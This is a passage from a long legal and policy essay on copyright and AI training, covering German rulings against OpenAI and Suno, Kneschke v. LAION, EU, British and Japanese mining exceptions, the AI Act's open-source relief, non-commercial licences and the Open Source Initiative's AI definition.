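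The American limit of $150,000 in damages applies to each work infringed, not to each download, so a million downloads of a model that had memorised one novel wouldn't raise the limit. A developer faces more danger if its model has memorised thousands of books. Cooper and colleagues say that damages for that many works, together with orders to destroy the models, could threaten the survival of the companies that train them.

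Destruction is a normal remedy for infringing copies, such as bootleg DVDs. A court could order Meta to delete its copies of a model, and could act against a website that hosts the weights if the author also sued the website. Neither order would apply to people who had already downloaded the model, and the author would have to sue them one at a time.

The German orders show the same difficulty. The court told OpenAI not to store the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It gave Suno a similar order, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and told it to pay damages and report what it had earned from four of the six songs. Suno can comply by taking its models off the German servers it uses. A developer of open weights could block downloads from Germany, but it couldn't remove the copies already on German laptops.

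Training somewhere else would not help a developer much either. The court applied American fair use law, found that Suno had no defence, and also ordered it to stop copying the songs for training in the United States. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* calls this the first European ruling to impose liability for training that took place entirely outside the EU. But the court had jurisdiction because of a German law on collecting societies, so a novelist suing on her own might not get the same result.

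Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court accepted that removing a work from a finished model is hard, and suggests that a provider could comply through filters, licences or retraining for future versions. A developer can buy a licence after releasing a model if the author is willing to sell one. Otherwise, it can pay damages for the old model and train the next one more carefully.

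Testing a model before release would be much easier than recalling it. Cooper and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments, most of which tested one book on one model, and used 394 days of processor time, or about three hours per experiment. At that rate, a company with a thousand processors could test a new model against all of the nearly 200,000 books in Books3 in less than a month. Testing a very large model would take longer, but the developer would learn which books it was about to distribute with the weights.

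## What non-commercial limits change under statutes and licences

American judges weigh commerciality along with other factors in a fair use case, whereas legislatures elsewhere have often decided in advance how much it matters. Creative Commons notes that many countries have copyright exceptions specifically for scientific or non-commercial uses. A developer whose purpose falls outside an exception can't rely on it.

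A non-commercial limit in the model's own licence is weak evidence of why the developer copied the books. A university might train a model purely for research and then let banks use it, and a company might train a model to make money but offer it free only to hobbyists.

### Exceptions in the EU, Britain and Japan

Stober and Dornis (2025), in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*, describe the main exceptions outside the United States. They differ in how much the copier's purpose matters:

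| Rule | Who may copy | For what purpose | Can an author refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Text and data mining for scientific research | No |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone | Text and data mining for any purpose | Yes, by opting out |
| UK, section 29A | Anyone | Computational analysis for non-commercial research | No |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone | Uses that don't involve enjoying the work's expression | No, but the use must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests |

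Like the two EU exceptions, the British one requires lawful access to the works.

Article 3 depends on the definition of a research organisation and doesn't mention commercial use. The organisation must be non-profit, put all its profits back into research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. A company with decisive influence over it must not get preferential access to the results. A qualifying organisation may keep its copies to verify its research. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have to use Article 4, which lets them keep copies only as long as the mining requires.

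Neither article makes any allowance for free release, so a company that gives its model away has to respect the same opt-outs as one that sells access. Both articles also permit copying but not distributing the copies. If a model's weights contain most of a novel, as Llama 3.1 70B's do, a research institute could lawfully copy the novel for training and still have no permission to publish the model.

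The British exception is the strictest about purpose. It covers analysis for the "sole purpose of research for a non-commercial purpose", so a university that trains a model partly to supply companies would have difficulty qualifying. It also forbids researchers from passing a copy to anyone else without the owner's permission. In the Getty case, the High Court found that Stable Diffusion's weights store no copy. If that finding survives the appeal, it would therefore help a British university that wanted to publish a model.

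Japan's Article 30-4 applies equally to a charity and a company that sells its model, because it depends on whether the copier wants people to enjoy the work's expression, not on whether the copying is commercial. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs said in 2024 guidance that a developer has such a purpose if it trains a model on particular works to make it output their creative expression. Stober and Dornis call the exception one of the most permissive in the world but say that its scope is far from clear. A developer would probably have a good case in Japan for publishing a general model and a weaker one for publishing a model designed to imitate a single novelist's books, whether or not it charged for them.

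### Kneschke v. LAION

The leading European case about giving away the results of copying concerns a dataset rather than a model. LAION, a German non-profit, began building LAION-5B in the second half of 2021 and offers it free to anyone. The dataset is a table of 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, each with a written description, and developers use it to train image generators. LAION took the links and descriptions from an existing collection, downloaded the pictures, and used software to filter out pairs in which the picture and description didn't match well enough.

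LAION downloaded one of the pictures, a photograph by Robert Kneschke, as a watermarked preview from a stock agency's website. Kneschke sued over the download, pointing out that commercial companies also used the dataset and arguing that LAION wasn't doing research of its own.

The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024 under Germany's version of Article 3. It held that research includes preparatory work, such as building a dataset that others can later learn from. It also held that LAION's purpose was non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset away, and that use by companies didn't change this. Kneschke argued that a company had paid for the dataset and that people at LAION worked for such companies. The court answered that a company's business doesn't become LAION's because a LAION member works there. To exclude LAION from the exception, Kneschke had to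 show that a company had both decisive influence over LAION and preferential access to its results.

This is a generous view of free release, much more favourable to LAION than the American ruling about the archbishop's website would be. It also allows what critics call data laundering, because a company that waits for a free dataset can get it without influence or preferential access.

Kneschke appealed and lost again on 10 December 2025. According to the Hamburg appeal court's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), the judges agreed that building the dataset was applied research and that companies' use of it made no difference unless they had decisive influence over LAION. But they held that LAION could also rely on Germany's version of Article 4, which the lower court had doubted. Article 4 also covers businesses, so LAION would have won even if it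 had built the dataset for profit.

The dispute over Article 4 concerned the agency's terms of use, which banned automated programs from downloading anything on its website. The appeal court accepted that Kneschke could rely on the agency's ban, but held that the ban was not machine-readable. According to *LAION Round 2* (2025), an analysis by the European digital policy group Open Future, the court required that a program be able to interpret the ban and skip the protected pictures automatically, not just load the text. The court judged this by the technology of 2021, before language models that could read such a clause were widely available. Open Future doubts that the same facts would produce the same result in 2025.

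The appeal court allowed a further appeal. Preiss (September 2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that Germany's top civil court was poised to send the case to the EU's highest court, with questions about mining, opt-outs and research.

### From a free dataset to a free model

As Open Future points out, LAION copied the pictures to check their descriptions with an already trained model, not to train one. The rulings are therefore good evidence about research institutes that assemble data, but weaker evidence about those that train models.

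Another difference matters more for authors. LAION gives out links, so a company that wants to train on the pictures has to download them itself and needs its own legal basis for doing so. In the EU that basis is usually Article 4, which requires the company to respect any opt-out.

Published weights don't provide this second check. Suppose a newspaper opts out of mining. A university may ignore the opt-out under Article 3, train a model on the newspaper's articles for research, and publish the weights under the MIT licence. A company that couldn't have trained on those articles itself can then download the model and sell a service based on it. Unless the weights contain the articles, the company hasn't copied the newspaper's work, so the opt-out doesn't apply to it.

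The university could reasonably argue that Article 3 exists to stop publishers from vetoing research. A non-commercial licence of the kind Atkinson proposes would better respect the newspaper's choice, but Article 3 doesn't require one.

### Like Company v. Google

The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on whether the EU's text and data mining exceptions cover AI training. Its first generative AI case comes from Hungary, where the online news publisher Like Company sued Google over the Gemini chatbot. Like Company relies on a right that EU law gives press publishers over online use of their publications, and doesn't claim copyright in its articles.

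*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the publisher's only example. In July 2023 a Like Company website reported that a Hungarian singer wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Gemini to summarise the article. Gemini's response included a 25-metre pool and objections from critics, neither of which was in the article.

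The Hungarian court asked the EU's highest court four questions, two of them about training. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose job is to propose an independent solution to the judges, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He thinks the judges should decline to answer the training questions, according to the court's Spanish press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). Nobody had shown that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he thinks training isn't an online use of a press publication anyway.

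He then answered the questions in case the judges disagreed. He said the mining exception in Article 4 generally permits developers to train language models on protected works without paying. Google earns money from Gemini, so on this view the exception covers commercial models too, and free release would add little to a developer's legal position. Free release also wouldn't excuse a developer that failed to comply with Article 4.

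*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on the opinion, sets out two conditions. First, developers need lawful access, so they must not collect text from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries or bypass technical protection. Second, they must respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as one, and thinks that even a ban in a website's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. Under that test, the wording that did not protect Kneschke in 2021 might work today.

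The lawful access condition would be a serious problem for a developer that trained on LibGen or Books3. Stober and Dornis think the rules for non-commercial research cover even pirated files, if anyone can download them freely. That is hard to reconcile with a lawful access requirement, and Szpunar's reading of the same requirement in Article 4 seems much more natural.

The opinion doesn't settle the law, because the judges, who have begun deliberating, don't have to follow it. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also warns that he sometimes gives only a "provisional view" on the hypothetical questions and may refine it in later cases.

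His advice on the chatbot's answers is less favourable to Google. Gemini can fetch web pages while it answers a question, and Szpunar thinks this may infringe a publisher's rights if Gemini bypasses a paywall or repeats an article's wording so recognisably that nobody needs the original. Repeating the facts is allowed. The company that runs the chatbot would be responsible if such use is part of its business model or if it hasn't taken adequate measures to prevent it. With an open-weight model, that would usually be whoever connects the model to the web and offers it to the public, rather than the developer who published the weights.

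### Whether training is mining at all

Stober and Dornis argue that generative training isn't text and data mining. If they are right, neither European exception covers it. People mine data to discover something, such as which chords tend to follow one another in a body of songs. Developers train a generative model to produce new material resembling its training data, and anything they learn about that data is incidental.

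Accepting this argument would hurt research institutes as much as companies. A university that trained a language model without permission would have no mining exception to rely on, even if it did so purely for research and published the model under a non-commercial licence.

The directive's wording makes the argument difficult. It defines mining as "any automated analytical technique" that analyses text and data to generate information, including patterns and correlations. Training fits this definition fairly well, because it adjusts the model's weights to capture which words tend to follow which. Stober and Dornis have a stronger point when they say that generating a competing song is not what people meant by data mining, but a legislature can write a rule broad enough to cover a technology it didn't foresee.

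The Munich court that ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics (LG München I, 2025) takes an intermediate position. According to an editor's headnote to the judgment, it held that Germany's version of Article 4 covers copies a developer makes while preparing training data, but not while training the model. Szpunar also treats preparation, training and the finished model separately, but his general conclusion favours developers much more.

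### What the AI Act lifts for open models

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation mainly about the safety of AI systems, does give something back to developers who release their models freely. Article 53 imposes four main duties on a company or institute that offers a general-purpose model in the EU:

1. Write technical documentation and give it to regulators on request.
2. Give information about the model to companies that build it into their own products.
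3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs.
4. Publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

The Act lifts the first two duties for models under a free and open-source licence if the developer also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It still requires the copyright policy and the summary because, according to its preamble, releasing a model under an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal what the developer trained on or how it complied with copyright law. DeepSeek's release of V4 is an example.

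The EU has therefore given open developers some credit for their generosity by lifting some duties, but it has kept those that help authors find out whether a developer respected their wishes. The lifted duties concern engineers and regulators, who can learn a good deal from a published model. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar refers rightsholders to the summary when they ask how to check that a developer respected an opt-out. The summary doesn't have to list individual works, so a novelist may well not find her book there, though a newspaper may find its website.

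The relief doesn't extend to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens and then by six. For the larger of the two runs behind Comma, the model trained on openly licensed text, that gives:

6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²²

That is less than a hundredth of the threshold. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B, nearly four times the threshold. So the relief mostly benefits developers of small and medium-sized models, while developers of the most capable open-weight models can expect all four duties to apply.

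### Why a non-commercial licence loses the relief

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which models qualify. A licence does not count as free and open-source if it allows only research or non-commercial use, restricts products with more than a certain number of users, or requires a separate licence for some commercial uses. The licences for Llama 4 and Kimi K3 would fail this test.

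A developer can also lose the relief by charging for the model. Under the guidelines, this includes less obvious ways of making money, such as offering a free licence to academics and a paid one to businesses, or releasing a model that people can't properly use without buying support. An optional paid service does not count if anyone can use the model fully without it.

The Commission's position fits the purpose of the relief. The Act's preamble says that open models can contribute to research, innovation and growth. A start-up can't build a business on a model it may use only for research, so a developer that imposes such a limit provides less of the benefit the EU wanted to encourage.

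The result may still look perverse to an author. The British exception lets a researcher copy a novel only for a non-commercial purpose. If she then publishes her model in the EU under a non-commercial licence, she takes on more paperwork than if she had let every company use it. The rules don't strictly conflict, because one concerns why she copied the novel and the other concerns what she lets people do with the model. But together they encourage her to copy the novel for non-commercial research and then release the model for commercial use.

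### Training on works marked non-commercial

Some authors already set their own non-commercial limits. A lecturer might post her course notes under a Creative Commons "NonCommercial" licence that lets anyone copy and adapt them, with credit, for purposes "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". The condition applies to the purpose of the use, regardless of who the user is, so a charity can breach it and a company can comply with it.

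As with copyleft, the licence's conditions bind a company that trains on the notes only if no copyright exception permits the training. The company may therefore ignore the non-commercial condition if an American court finds that its training is fair use, or if Article 30-4 covers the training in Japan.

In the EU, the non-commercial mark on the lecturer's notes may not count as an opt-out from Article 4. Creative Commons attaches machine-readable information to its licences, but an author has to reserve her rights expressly, and allowing the public to make non-commercial uses doesn't clearly forbid companies to mine the notes. The Hamburg appeal court was troubled that the agency's terms didn't mention mining and that a program would have to interpret them. The lecturer would be wise to add an explicit opt-out.

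Where no exception applies, the company has to comply with the licence or stop using the notes. Under Creative Commons' guidance on AI training, the non-commercial condition covers every stage, from copying the notes to sharing the trained model. On this reading, a company that trains a model to sell access to it breaches the condition as soon as it copies the notes. A university that copies them to train a model for research doesn't, but it could breach the condition later if it shares the model for commercial purposes.

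Suppose the university wants to publish its model under the MIT licence. If the weights contain recoverable passages from the notes, it can't license those passages for commercial use, because it doesn't hold the rights to them. Even if the weights contain none, the lecturer could argue that the university copied her notes to supply companies, and that the copying was therefore never non-commercial. An MIT release planned from the beginning would be fairly good evidence for her, and stronger evidence than a release decided on two years later.

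Under the current version of the licence, the university's permission ends automatically when it breaks the terms, and returns if it corrects the breach within 30 days of discovering it. That is harder for a university that has published its weights than for a website owner, who can take down a page.

Developers who want to publish under a permissive licence can avoid the question by leaving such works out, as the Common Pile team did. They lose some useful text, but much less than if they left out everything under copyright.

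### Whether a limit on weights binds anyone

A developer that puts a non-commercial licence on its own model may have no copyright in the weights. Copyright generally protects what a human author creates. Engineers choose the training data, the architecture and the settings, but a program computes the individual weights.

A developer could compare itself to a photographer, who also leaves much of the work to a machine. The comparison has some force, since a different team would have made different choices and got a different model. But a photographer can see roughly what the picture will look like, whereas an engineer neither knows nor cares what any particular weight will be.

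Other rights don't fit weights much better. British law gives copyright in some computer-generated works to the person who arranged for their creation, but weights would first have to count as a literary work or something similar. The EU's database right protects investment in collecting existing data, but not in creating new data. Secrecy can protect weights on a company's own servers, but not once the company publishes them.

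In early 2023, Meta offered the first Llama to approved researchers for non-commercial use, and someone leaked the weights. Meta then claimed copyright in the model when it asked GitHub to remove a tool for downloading the weights. The request doesn't establish that a court would have agreed.

If there is no copyright in a model's weights, the licence may still work as a contract. Suppose a researcher accepts a non-commercial licence, downloads a model and reposts it on another website without the terms. A start-up finds it there and builds a product on it. If the weights were protected by copyright, the developer could sue the start-up for infringement even though the two had never dealt with each other. With only a contract, the developer could sue the researcher for breach but would have trouble enforcing the terms against the start-up, which never agreed to them.

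This uncertainty matters a great deal for non-commercial licences and for terms like Moonshot AI's, because they depend on the developer's power to refuse permission. It hardly affects an MIT release, whose users would be just as free if the developer had no rights to license.

The developer controls a non-commercial limit. A novelist isn't a party to the licence between MiniMax and someone who downloads its model, so she usually can't enforce it. The developer can choose not to enforce the limit, loosen it for the next model, as MiniMax did after M2.7, or charge companies for permission to use the model commercially. People can still make money under such a limit, but the developer decides who does and has a strong incentive to favour itself.

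### Reassuring authors or qualifying as open source

For a developer that wants to publish weights without authors' permission, a non-commercial limit on the model is the release term that most directly addresses authors' complaints about other people's profits. But it also disqualifies the model as open source, because the Open Source Initiative's rules don't allow a licence to exclude commercial users.

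The best case for the limit is that it would protect the market for training licences, because a bank that wanted its own model couldn't simply download the university's. The limit would also forbid anyone to generate a thousand romance novels with the model and sell them on Kindle. Researchers could still test the model for memorised books.

A non-commercial licence would do nothing for an author who objects to the copying itself. It also wouldn't stop people from giving away the novels they generate, which might reduce her sales more than charging for them would. The worst offenders, such as someone who floods Kindle with books under a hundred false names, are probably the least likely to read the licence, and it won't deter them.

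One argument for a permissive licence is that a non-commercial one excludes start-ups and small software firms as well as banks, and often freelance translators who want help with a paid job. Others can't tell whether they are excluded, such as a teacher who shares worksheets on a blog with advertisements or a charity that charges for a course. Large companies can train their own model or pay a lawyer to find out, so the uncertainty most affects people who can do neither. The programmer who released her code for everyone to use would also have reason to object, since she let companies use her work but can't use the resulting model in her own business.

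How the developer justified its copying should matter more than a general preference for open or restricted models. If a university copied novels under an exception for research, it has a good reason to limit the model to research too, because research was the ground for giving the authors no say. If it trained only on text whose authors allowed commercial use, a non-commercial licence would add a protection that none of them had asked for. A company that trained under Article 4 falls in between, because the authors whose work it used could opt out, although many may not have known this.

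A developer with both kinds of text could train two models and license them separately. The maker of the small medical model did something similar but kept one of its two versions private. Releasing that version under a non-commercial licence would have let researchers use both, though companies could still have used only the public one.

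## How the Open Source Initiative has treated weights and training data

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software. In October 2024 it published a second definition, for AI. To meet it, developers must disclose far more than most do when they publish weights, but they can still train the model on books whose authors never agreed to that use.

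### Two rules written for software

The older definition from the Open Source Initiative (OSI) sets ten conditions, which *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains one by one. OSI derived them from the guidelines of Debian, an operating system built by volunteers. Two of the conditions cause most of the difficulty for language models.

Rule 2 requires a program to come with its source code, the text that programmers write and read. A compiler translates that text into machine code, which a computer can run but people can hardly follow, so someone who receives only the machine code will struggle to fix the program. The rule therefore requires "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program" and excludes deliberately garbled code and half-translated versions.

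Rule 6 bars a licence from excluding any field of use, and gives business and genetic research as examples. OSI explains that it wants commercial users to join the community. Rule 5 similarly bars a licence from excluding particular people or groups.

### Llama and the ban on excluding uses

Meta called Llama 2 open source when it released the model in 2023. The Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* welcomed the release but asked Meta to correct the description, because the licence restricted commercial use by some companies and came with an acceptable use policy. Rules 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition were enough for OSI to reject the licence. OSI didn't dispute that Meta might want to hold back its competitors, but said a licence that does so isn't open source.

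OSI objects to Meta's acceptable use policy, even though few people want a model to help build weapons. It argues that nobody can tell in advance which uses will turn out to be valuable. The Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, ended up in medical devices and rockets. Meta's policy restricted work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure, some of which could do a lot of good. OSI even objects to a clause requiring users to obey the law, because laws differ from place to place and some are unjust.

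The Open Source Initiative (OSI) did not consider later versions of Llama open source either. *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* says the Llama 3 licences kept the old restrictions and added new ones, including the exclusion of people in the European Union. This is a little too broad for Llama 4, at least, because its licence, as quoted by a commenter on OSI's forum under the same title, withholds rights only in the multimodal models. OSI added that Llama clearly fails to qualify as open source even without the new AI definition.

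By the same reasoning, MiniMax's ban on commercial use of M2.7 would fail, and so would Moonshot AI's revenue threshold for Kimi K3.

Rule 6 also prohibits some licence terms that authors might welcome. For example, a developer might try to protect novelists by forbidding users to generate romance novels for sale. That licence would exclude a field of use, so the model couldn't be open source, however carefully the developer had chosen its training data.

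### Why weights fit the source code rule badly

Rule 2 is harder to apply than rule 6. Weights resemble machine code in some ways. A program computed them, nobody can read them, and the developer started from the training data and the code that processed it. On this view, publishing only the weights is like publishing a program without its source code.

But programmers rarely edit a program's machine code, whereas people often change models by adjusting the weights. A company that wants a model to answer customers in Welsh will download the weights and train them a little further on Welsh text. It has no use for the original trillions of tokens and couldn't afford to process them again, so the weights are the preferred form for that job.

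The weights aren't the preferred form for other changes. Someone who wants a version of the model that never learned from a particular novel has to remove the book from the data and train again. The preferred form therefore depends on what a person wants to change, but rule 2 is written as if there were only one. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that nobody had a clear answer for AI when OSI began work on the new definition.

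### The three parts of the Open Source AI Definition

Version 1.0 begins with four freedoms, which it takes from the free software movement. Anyone must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms practical, the Open Source Initiative requires developers to supply three things:

1. **Data information.** The developer must describe the training data in enough detail for "a skilled person" to build "a substantially equivalent system". This means a complete description of all the data, including where it came from and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all the data that is publicly available or that others can get from third parties, and say where to find it.
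2. **Code.** The developer must publish the complete source code for preparing the data, training the model and running it, with the settings used.
3. **Parameters.** The developer must publish the weights and other configuration settings. These might include copies of the model saved at intermediate stages of training.

A developer may add a copyleft condition to any of the three.

The second requirement goes further than the software definition, which has never required programmers to publish their compiler. OSI explains that compilers follow common standards, so a programmer can substitute one for another, while every developer's training code is different.

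Under the definition, a developer also can't avoid the first two requirements by saying that it is releasing only "open source weights", because weights must come with the data information and code to be called that. DeepSeek V4's MIT licence complies with OSI's rule 6, but DeepSeek's brief account of the training data falls well short of the first requirement, so V4 is an open-weight model and not open source AI.

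### "OSI-approved terms"

The Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) definition of open source AI requires the code to be under "OSI-approved licenses", but the parameters and the data information need only be under "OSI-approved terms". OSI chose the looser word because copyright may not cover weights, in which case they may need no licence. The definition doesn't settle this question, but OSI still wants every release to state explicitly that the parameters are freely available to all. OSI also says that the word "terms" doesn't permit restrictions on use.

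In *Open Source When We Say So*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell objects to the AI definition making OSI's approval of a licence part of the test. He argues that before 2024, approval only recognised that a licence was already open source. The software definition never mentions OSI, and OSI has refused to approve some licences that met it because they duplicated existing ones. Mitchell imagines a complete release of data, code and weights under a new licence, written for neural networks, that lets anyone do anything. Under the AI definition, the release would not be open source AI until OSI had approved the licence.

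The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW, written the following year to cover everything in a model release, is roughly this kind of licence. Read literally, the definition would make the status of every model released under OpenMDW depend on a decision by OSI, even if the model's users already had all four freedoms.

Mitchell didn't follow the drafting and acknowledges that the phrase may have been included by accident. It may also do little harm, because developers who want to avoid disputes can choose MIT or Apache 2.0. But he is right that the wording gives OSI a new power, and OSI's explanation of "terms" doesn't address this.

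### Data that the developer can't share

The most disputed part of the definition is what it lets developers leave out. OSI sorts training data into four classes, all of which a developer may use:

| Class | Example | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | A government report in the public domain | Share the data |
| Public | An article on a news website | Say where to find it |
| Obtainable | A novel on sale as an e-book | Say where to get it, even if it costs money |
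| Unshareable | Hospital records | Describe it in detail |

OSI first justifies the fourth class with the example of medical data. A hospital can't publish its patients' records, but it can describe them well enough for another hospital to assemble a similar dataset from its own patients. OSI also mentions Indigenous knowledge, which communities may protect in ways that don't fit open licences.

Copyright is another reason. Laws that permit training on data often limit sharing it. The Open Source Initiative gives fair use data as an example, because a developer confident of its own defence can't promise that recipients of the data will have one. None of the four classes of data depends on whether the author agreed, so a developer can train on novels without permission, keep the copies private, and still release open source AI.

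The definition also does not require developers to train on lawful copies. A developer that downloaded its books from LibGen would have to disclose that, since it must say how it obtained its data. The disclosure would be very useful to authors who sued the developer, but the definition would not disqualify the model.

### The argument that training data isn't source code

OSI defends this position by arguing that training data isn't equivalent to source code. It contrasts a language model with the Linux kernel. People wrote the kernel's source code, other programmers can read and change it, and anyone can reliably rebuild the running program from it. A model acquires its abilities during training, often in ways its developers can't explain, and even they have trouble repeating the process exactly.

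This defence is convincing for the Welsh company, which wouldn't use the data even if it had it. It is weaker for a researcher who wants to study the model. To find out why the model gives a false account of an event, she may need to know whether the mistake came from one website or hundreds. She couldn't learn that from a description such as "news articles from 2015 to 2023, filtered for quality".

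One of the Open Source Initiative's examples supports its critics' case. In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James describes researchers who used Ai2's OLMo to study how models learn. They added new information to the training data and watched the model memorise or forget it. Steen-James says that open source AI comes with either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer built it. But these researchers used the full dataset, and a detailed account wouldn't have been enough.

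OSI also points out that its definition lets other people retrain a model without the data they can't get, using the published code and only open text. In practice, retraining takes as much computing as the developer used, and the new model may be much worse if the missing data mattered.

The promise of a "substantially equivalent system" has a similar weakness. If the developer trained on millions of books that it had bought and scanned, as Anthropic did, a skilled person could learn from the list exactly which books to buy, but only a rich company could afford them.

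### Fair use and the forum debate

In early 2024, before OSI settled its position, people debated the issue in a thread on OSI's public forum called *Training data access*. One participant, who had no settled view on the main question, warned that requiring open data would leave hardly any open source models except toys and research projects. The participant believed that nobody could train a strong language model from scratch on freely licensed text alone, and asked to be corrected if wrong.

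The Comma models of 2025 proved this wrong for small models but left the question open for large ones. Much the same is true of OSI's claim that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a "tiny" niche.

The same participant also argued, on principle, that open source has always relied partly on the limits of copyright, so open source AI shouldn't have to do without fair use. There is a good precedent, because copyright doesn't protect what a program does, and programmers have often relied on that to write free replacements for commercial software. But those programmers wrote the replacements themselves and could give users all of the source code. A developer that relies on fair use to train on books may be unable to give users the books, in which case users get less than open source software normally provides.

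The EU's text and data mining exceptions create the same difficulty because they don't let developers redistribute the works. An article on All Things Open, a site about open source, warns that a duty to publish every dataset could therefore force developers to infringe copyright or give up the exceptions.

Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat and a former OSI board member, raised a different problem in *Training data access*. He imagined two developers that train models on the same Flickr photographs. One ignores the photographers' possible claims and publishes the dataset with its model. The other withholds the photographs because it thinks that training on them is fair use but that publishing them might not be. Fontana asked why the first developer should get credit for being more open.

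His example is the best argument in the thread against requiring the data, because it shows that such a rule could reward the developer that is less careful with other people's work. From the photographers' point of view, the cautious developer has behaved better. But the example doesn't show that the second model's users are as free as the first's, and one could reasonably define users' freedom so that they aren't.

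Some participants in *Training data access* took that view. One considered full access to the original data a requirement for the freedom to study. Another post suggested that open source AI might not suit every purpose, and that OSI should start from the four freedoms instead of designing a definition around hard cases such as confidential data.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) chose a single broad exception for training data, though it could have made a narrow one for medical records and other private data. The case for a narrow exception is strong, but it doesn't extend to novels, whose rights holders object to copying rather than exposure. The example of hospital data therefore supports only part of the exception OSI chose.

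### How OSI drew the line

OSI's final report on the process traces the optional status of training data to a vote by volunteers. In February 2024 about thirty volunteers in four groups studied Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia and OpenCV, a library for computer vision. They voted on which components a person needs to use, study, modify and share each system. In the results, training code, model architecture and parameters were "required", code for preparing the data was "likely required", and training datasets were only "maybe required".

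The Open Source Initiative then drew what it admits was an arbitrary line between the last two categories. It wanted to test whether a definition that did not require the datasets would include Pythia, "whose dataset is legally challenged in the US", while excluding Grok, Phi and Llama. The definition did both, and the Initiative kept the line.

OSI tested its definition against familiar cases, which is reasonable, but it treated Pythia as a clear case of open source AI when people disagreed about whether models like it qualified. The volunteer groups weren't neutral either. Three of the six volunteers who studied Pythia worked for EleutherAI, which made it, and two of the eight who studied Llama 2 worked for Meta. Critics called the process undemocratic and the selection of volunteers biased. OSI lists these complaints in its report but doesn't answer them.

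OSI called its position on data the most contentious outcome of the process. In October 2024, OSI brought 18 experts to Paris to discuss how developers should design and license datasets, but their recommendations went into a separate white paper. OSI released version 1.0 less than three weeks after the meeting.

### The 2025 board election and the 2026 salons

The definition soon became an issue in OSI's 2025 board election, in which Fontana ran on a joint platform with Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects. According to FOSS Force (2025), a news site about free software, their most important proposal was to repeal the AI definition. Although Fontana had worried about rewarding reckless developers, he evidently did not support the final text. Kuhn gives his side in *Repeated Mistakes Lead to Unfair OSI Elections* (2025), which he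 warns is a biased account.

OSI left both of them out of the final tally, along with a third candidate, Bentley Hensel. The Open Source Initiative's *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* says that two of the three hadn't signed the board agreement and the other had returned it late. Fontana and Kuhn objected to a clause in the agreement, quoted in Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election*, that tells directors to "support publicly all Board decisions", including those that weren't unanimous. Under that clause, a director elected to repeal the definition would have had to defend it in public until the rest of the board agreed to repeal it.

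A defender of the board replied in *A Vision for OSI's Future* that such a rule is ordinary good governance. The post also says that OSI had to act quickly because laws such as the EU's AI Act needed a clear meaning for open source, and that OSI should improve the definition rather than abandon it.

OSI never published the votes for the excluded candidates, so the election doesn't show how many members wanted to repeal the definition. The Mozilla Foundation, SUSE, Bloomberg and several well-known AI researchers had endorsed version 1.0 by its launch, so FOSS Force overstated the opposition when it wrote that hardly anyone outside OSI liked the definition. FOSS Force counted Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition for software, among the critics.

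In April 2026, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) appointed Duane O'Brien as executive director (Open Source Initiative, 2026). FOSS Force (2026) noted at the time that he had given no hint of his views on the AI definition. That autumn, OSI began holding small meetings about the definition's future, starting with Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October and Barcelona on 27 October. Participants may repeat what they hear there but not who said it (Open Source Initiative, *Open Source AI Salons*, 2026). In 2024, OSI had planned for a committee to suggest revisions every quarter, but its website still listed version 1.0 when it published *ATO 2026* (Open Source Initiative, 2026) on 1 December.

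In its September 2026 statement, OSI praises open weights for giving people more choice than closed models do, but says they provide only some of the four freedoms. The statement doesn't revisit the question of training data.

### Pythia passes and StarCoder2 doesn't

During the drafting, volunteers reviewed 13 systems against early versions of the definition. Most couldn't finish because they couldn't find the necessary documents. The Open Source Initiative reports these results:

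| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder, T5 |
| Would probably pass with different terms | BLOOM, StarCoder2, Falcon |
| Failed | Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2, Mixtral |

The list is a useful guide to what OSI had in mind, but OSI says the results are not certifications. As with software, it reviews legal documents, not individual systems. The policy group Open Future argued in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* that somebody will have to check the systems as well. Checking whether a developer has described its data completely is much harder than reviewing a licence, which a lawyer can read in an afternoon, and OSI has no plans to do it.

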